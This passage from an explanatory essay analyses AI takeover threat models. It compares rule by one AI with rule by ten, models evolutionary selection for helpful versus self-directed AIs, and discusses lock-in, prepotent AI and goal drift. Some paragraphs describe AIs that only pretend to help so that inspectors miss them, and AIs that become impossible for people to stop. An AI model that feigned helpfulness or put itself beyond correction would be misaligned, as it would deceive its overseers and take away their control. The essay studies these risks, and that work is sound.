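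The other way is to change which minds succeed, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A single country could not keep this up. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and such a tax reduces one country's growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year. After 200 years the taxing country has about an eighth of their combined output, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. Selection would then be acting between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to outgrow it.

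The conclusion follows almost by definition. The world's countries would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition if they all signed a treaty to tax outsourcing and could reliably enforce it. So the argument supports binding global coordination, and rule by one AI is only one form of that. The argument also concerns what a singleton could do, and while a machine that had taken over the world's computers could protect friendship and music from competition, it would need some reason to care about them.

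### Selection for and against helpful AI

Lo and Zhao reach a more mixed verdict on competition than Bostrom does. Each copy of an AI in their model either spends part of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on making more copies. They call the first kind of behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Helping people slows an AI's growth in normal times, but it acts as insurance, because after a shock people prefer to repair the copies that have helped them. Suppose that people always recognise helpful copies and repair only those. Selection then favours a share of helpful behaviour equal to

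$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each AI generation, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. *h*<sub>*A*</sub> is the AIs' capacity to repair themselves, and *h*<sub>*H*</sub> is people's capacity to repair them.

If shocks have a 2 per cent chance, helping carries a 10 per cent penalty and AIs can't repair themselves, selection favours AIs that help people one-fifth of the time. The first shock destroys any lineage that never helps. But once the AIs' own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of people's, the favoured share of time spent helping falls to zero. That share can fall even if the AIs get no better at repairs, because more of them have to share the same human repair crews.

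People can also restrict AIs that they judge to be self-directed, but stronger penalties don't always work better. Suppose that helping reduces an AI's new copies by 10 per cent, that pretending to help reduces them by 15 per cent, and that inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. If the penalty removes 30 per cent of an offender's new copies, honest helpers make the most copies. If it removes 90 per cent, pretenders make the most, because honest AIs lose so many copies when inspectors misjudge them. As in Harris's model, the AI that eventually wins might only have looked helpful.

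The model predicts that when people give up control, alignment will decline unless helpful AIs still get something in return. If helping lowers an AI's fitness by 5 per cent, people repair every AI alike and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 AI generations.

A lone AI would have no selfish rivals to overtake it, but selection would not favour helping people either. The closest case Lo and Zhao model is one in which all copies of a lineage act together while the lineage still competes with others. The lineage can then no longer hedge by mixing behaviours, so selection favours either constant help or none. With the same 2 per cent chance of shocks, 10 per cent cost and perfect recognition, selection favours full alignment only while the AIs' repair capacity is below about 0.6 per cent of people's. An AI that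 acts as one is therefore more helpful than a mixed lineage when it depends completely on people, but much quicker to abandon them if its dependence is less than complete.

The model is better at showing the direction of these pressures than at predicting outcomes. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, and selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. When they added a reward for helpful AIs in normal times, worth 20 per cent of an AI's usual resources, the figure rose to 36 per cent. They warn against treating either figure as a real-world probability, because nobody knows the true ranges of the assumptions.

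Another test used 1,000 simulations that began from the same starting point and differed only in their random shocks. Within ten human generations, alignment had become strong enough to secure human growth in 52 per cent of the runs. In the others it had not, and in the example shown, the human population dwindled towards zero while the AIs multiplied. No agent in the model chose either outcome, so competition and luck can also permanently settle the future of a world divided among many agents.

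### One agent or ten

Rule by one agent would remove the processes that now limit the damage when a government goes bad. Bostrom points out that rivals may overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people may leave. Technologies from abroad may eventually reach those who stay, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Nobody under a bad singleton could emigrate or look abroad for an example. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but only a good one would have reason to do so.

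Suppose that any AI powerful enough to rule has a 70 per cent chance of being good for people and a 30 per cent chance of being bad. If one AI rules the world, the chance of total failure is 30 per cent. If ten AIs each rule a tenth of the world and turn out good or bad independently, the chance that all ten are bad is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 170,000. On average, seven-tenths of the world is well governed in either case, but with ten rulers a mix of good and bad government is very likely. How much safer ten rulers are depends on what one bad AI can do to the others.

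One AI ruler is far safer than ten AIs, however, if a single bad AI can ruin the whole world, perhaps with an engineered disease. The ruler has a 70 per cent chance of being good, while the chance that all ten AIs are good is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8 per cent.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. If the good AIs could restrain up to three bad ones, ten AIs would avoid disaster 65 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one AI would. If they could restrain up to four, the figure would be 85 per cent. So whether many AIs are safer than one depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier, and an invention that made attack easier could change which is safer.

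Ten AIs might also be less independent than they look, since competing models already tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is some chance that shared training makes all ten alike, in which case there is a 70 per cent chance that they are all good, and that otherwise they are independent.

| Rulers | All bad | All good |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 30% | 70% |
| Ten independent AIs | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
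| Ten AIs, 50% chance that they turn out alike | 15% | 36% |
| Ten AIs, 90% chance that they turn out alike | 27% | 63% |

If ten AIs have a 90 per cent chance of turning out alike, relying on them is almost the same gamble as relying on one. Shared training removes most of the protection that variety offers in the first case, but it makes the second case much less dangerous. A world in which ten companies train AI the same way could therefore have most of the risks of a singleton without a singleton's ability to end arms races.

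The figure of 70 per cent is invented, and it may be much too generous to an AI that seized power. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain why an AI could be deadly without being hostile. People need oxygen, clean water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, whereas machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Many large changes to the Earth would kill people if they went far enough, so an AI that remade the planet for its own purposes would have to take care not to kill them. Critch and Krueger compare an AI that developers built without such care to a planet chosen at random, which would most likely be uninhabitable. They leave open how much care would be enough.

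### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state that those living in it can no longer reverse. Growiec and Prettner treat an AI takeover as irreversible. Critch and Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or undo the change even if they all agreed to. People might still be able to influence the direction of the change. Critch and Krueger add that an AI could become prepotent after its release, so its developers might not notice when they lost the ability to stop it.

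Their definition covers a single AI or a collection of them, and it doesn't require great intelligence. A virus can kill a far more complex animal just by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond. Many competing AIs could therefore exclude people from decisions as firmly as one could, though a single AI in control could at least decide to let them back in.

The rule of one AI might last longer than a human dictatorship. Dictators grow old and die, their generals plot against them, and foreign powers sometimes overthrow them. An AI wouldn't age, would have no foreign powers to fear, and might read its subordinates' memories. Bostrom thinks that a singleton could be stable for ever if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent any internal challenge.

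Even a ruler that nobody could remove might change. An agent normally has a reason to protect its goals, because a later version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Exact copying is easy for software, but Bostrom points out that growth, learning and new abilities can alter a mind in unforeseen ways. He suggests "safety pacts", in which a mind gives trusted agents the power to reverse changes it would not have approved in advance. A trusted agent could be an earlier copy of the same mind. That might work well for small changes, but after a large one the agent would have to judge a mind much cleverer than itself, which is close to the problem people face with AI.

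Bostrom also imagines a singleton that spreads through space and has to keep distant colonies loyal for millions of years. As its technology improves, it checks each new generation more strictly, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. The same idea applies to an AI that redesigns itself, but its goals can last for ever only if the risks from each redesign add up to a finite total. If the chance that its goals change is 10 per cent at the first redesign and halves each time after that, the AI has about an 81 per cent chance of keeping its goals for ever. If the chance is instead 10 per cent divided by the number of the redesign (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), it also approaches zero, but the AI has only about a 24 per cent chance of keeping its goals through a million redesigns and is certain to lose them eventually.

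Changing goals would be worse for a world with one good ruler than for a world with ten. Suppose that a good ruler has a 5 per cent chance of turning bad in each century. In the world with ten, each bad ruler also has a 20 per cent chance of being overthrown or reformed in each century, thanks to its neighbours. The average share of good rulers then settles at

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.05} = 80\%$$

A lone ruler has no neighbours to correct it if it is bad. If nothing else corrects it either, the chance that the world has a good ruler falls from 70 per cent at the start to 42 per cent after ten centuries and 5 per cent after fifty. If the lone AI could keep its goals from ever changing, the chance would stay at 70 per cent, but an AI that started bad would also stay bad for ever. These figures assume that no bad ruler can destroy its neighbours. If one could, having neighbours would no longer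 be an advantage.

Perfectly stable values might not be desirable even in a good ruler. A singleton that had fixed the values of most European governments in 1700 would have kept slavery legal and women out of politics, and many well-meaning people of the time would have approved. People today presumably hold some views that their descendants will find just as shocking, though they don't know which. An AI that kept its makers' best intentions for ever would also keep their mistakes. One that remained open to persuasion could correct the mistakes, but somebody might also persuade it to give up the good intentions.
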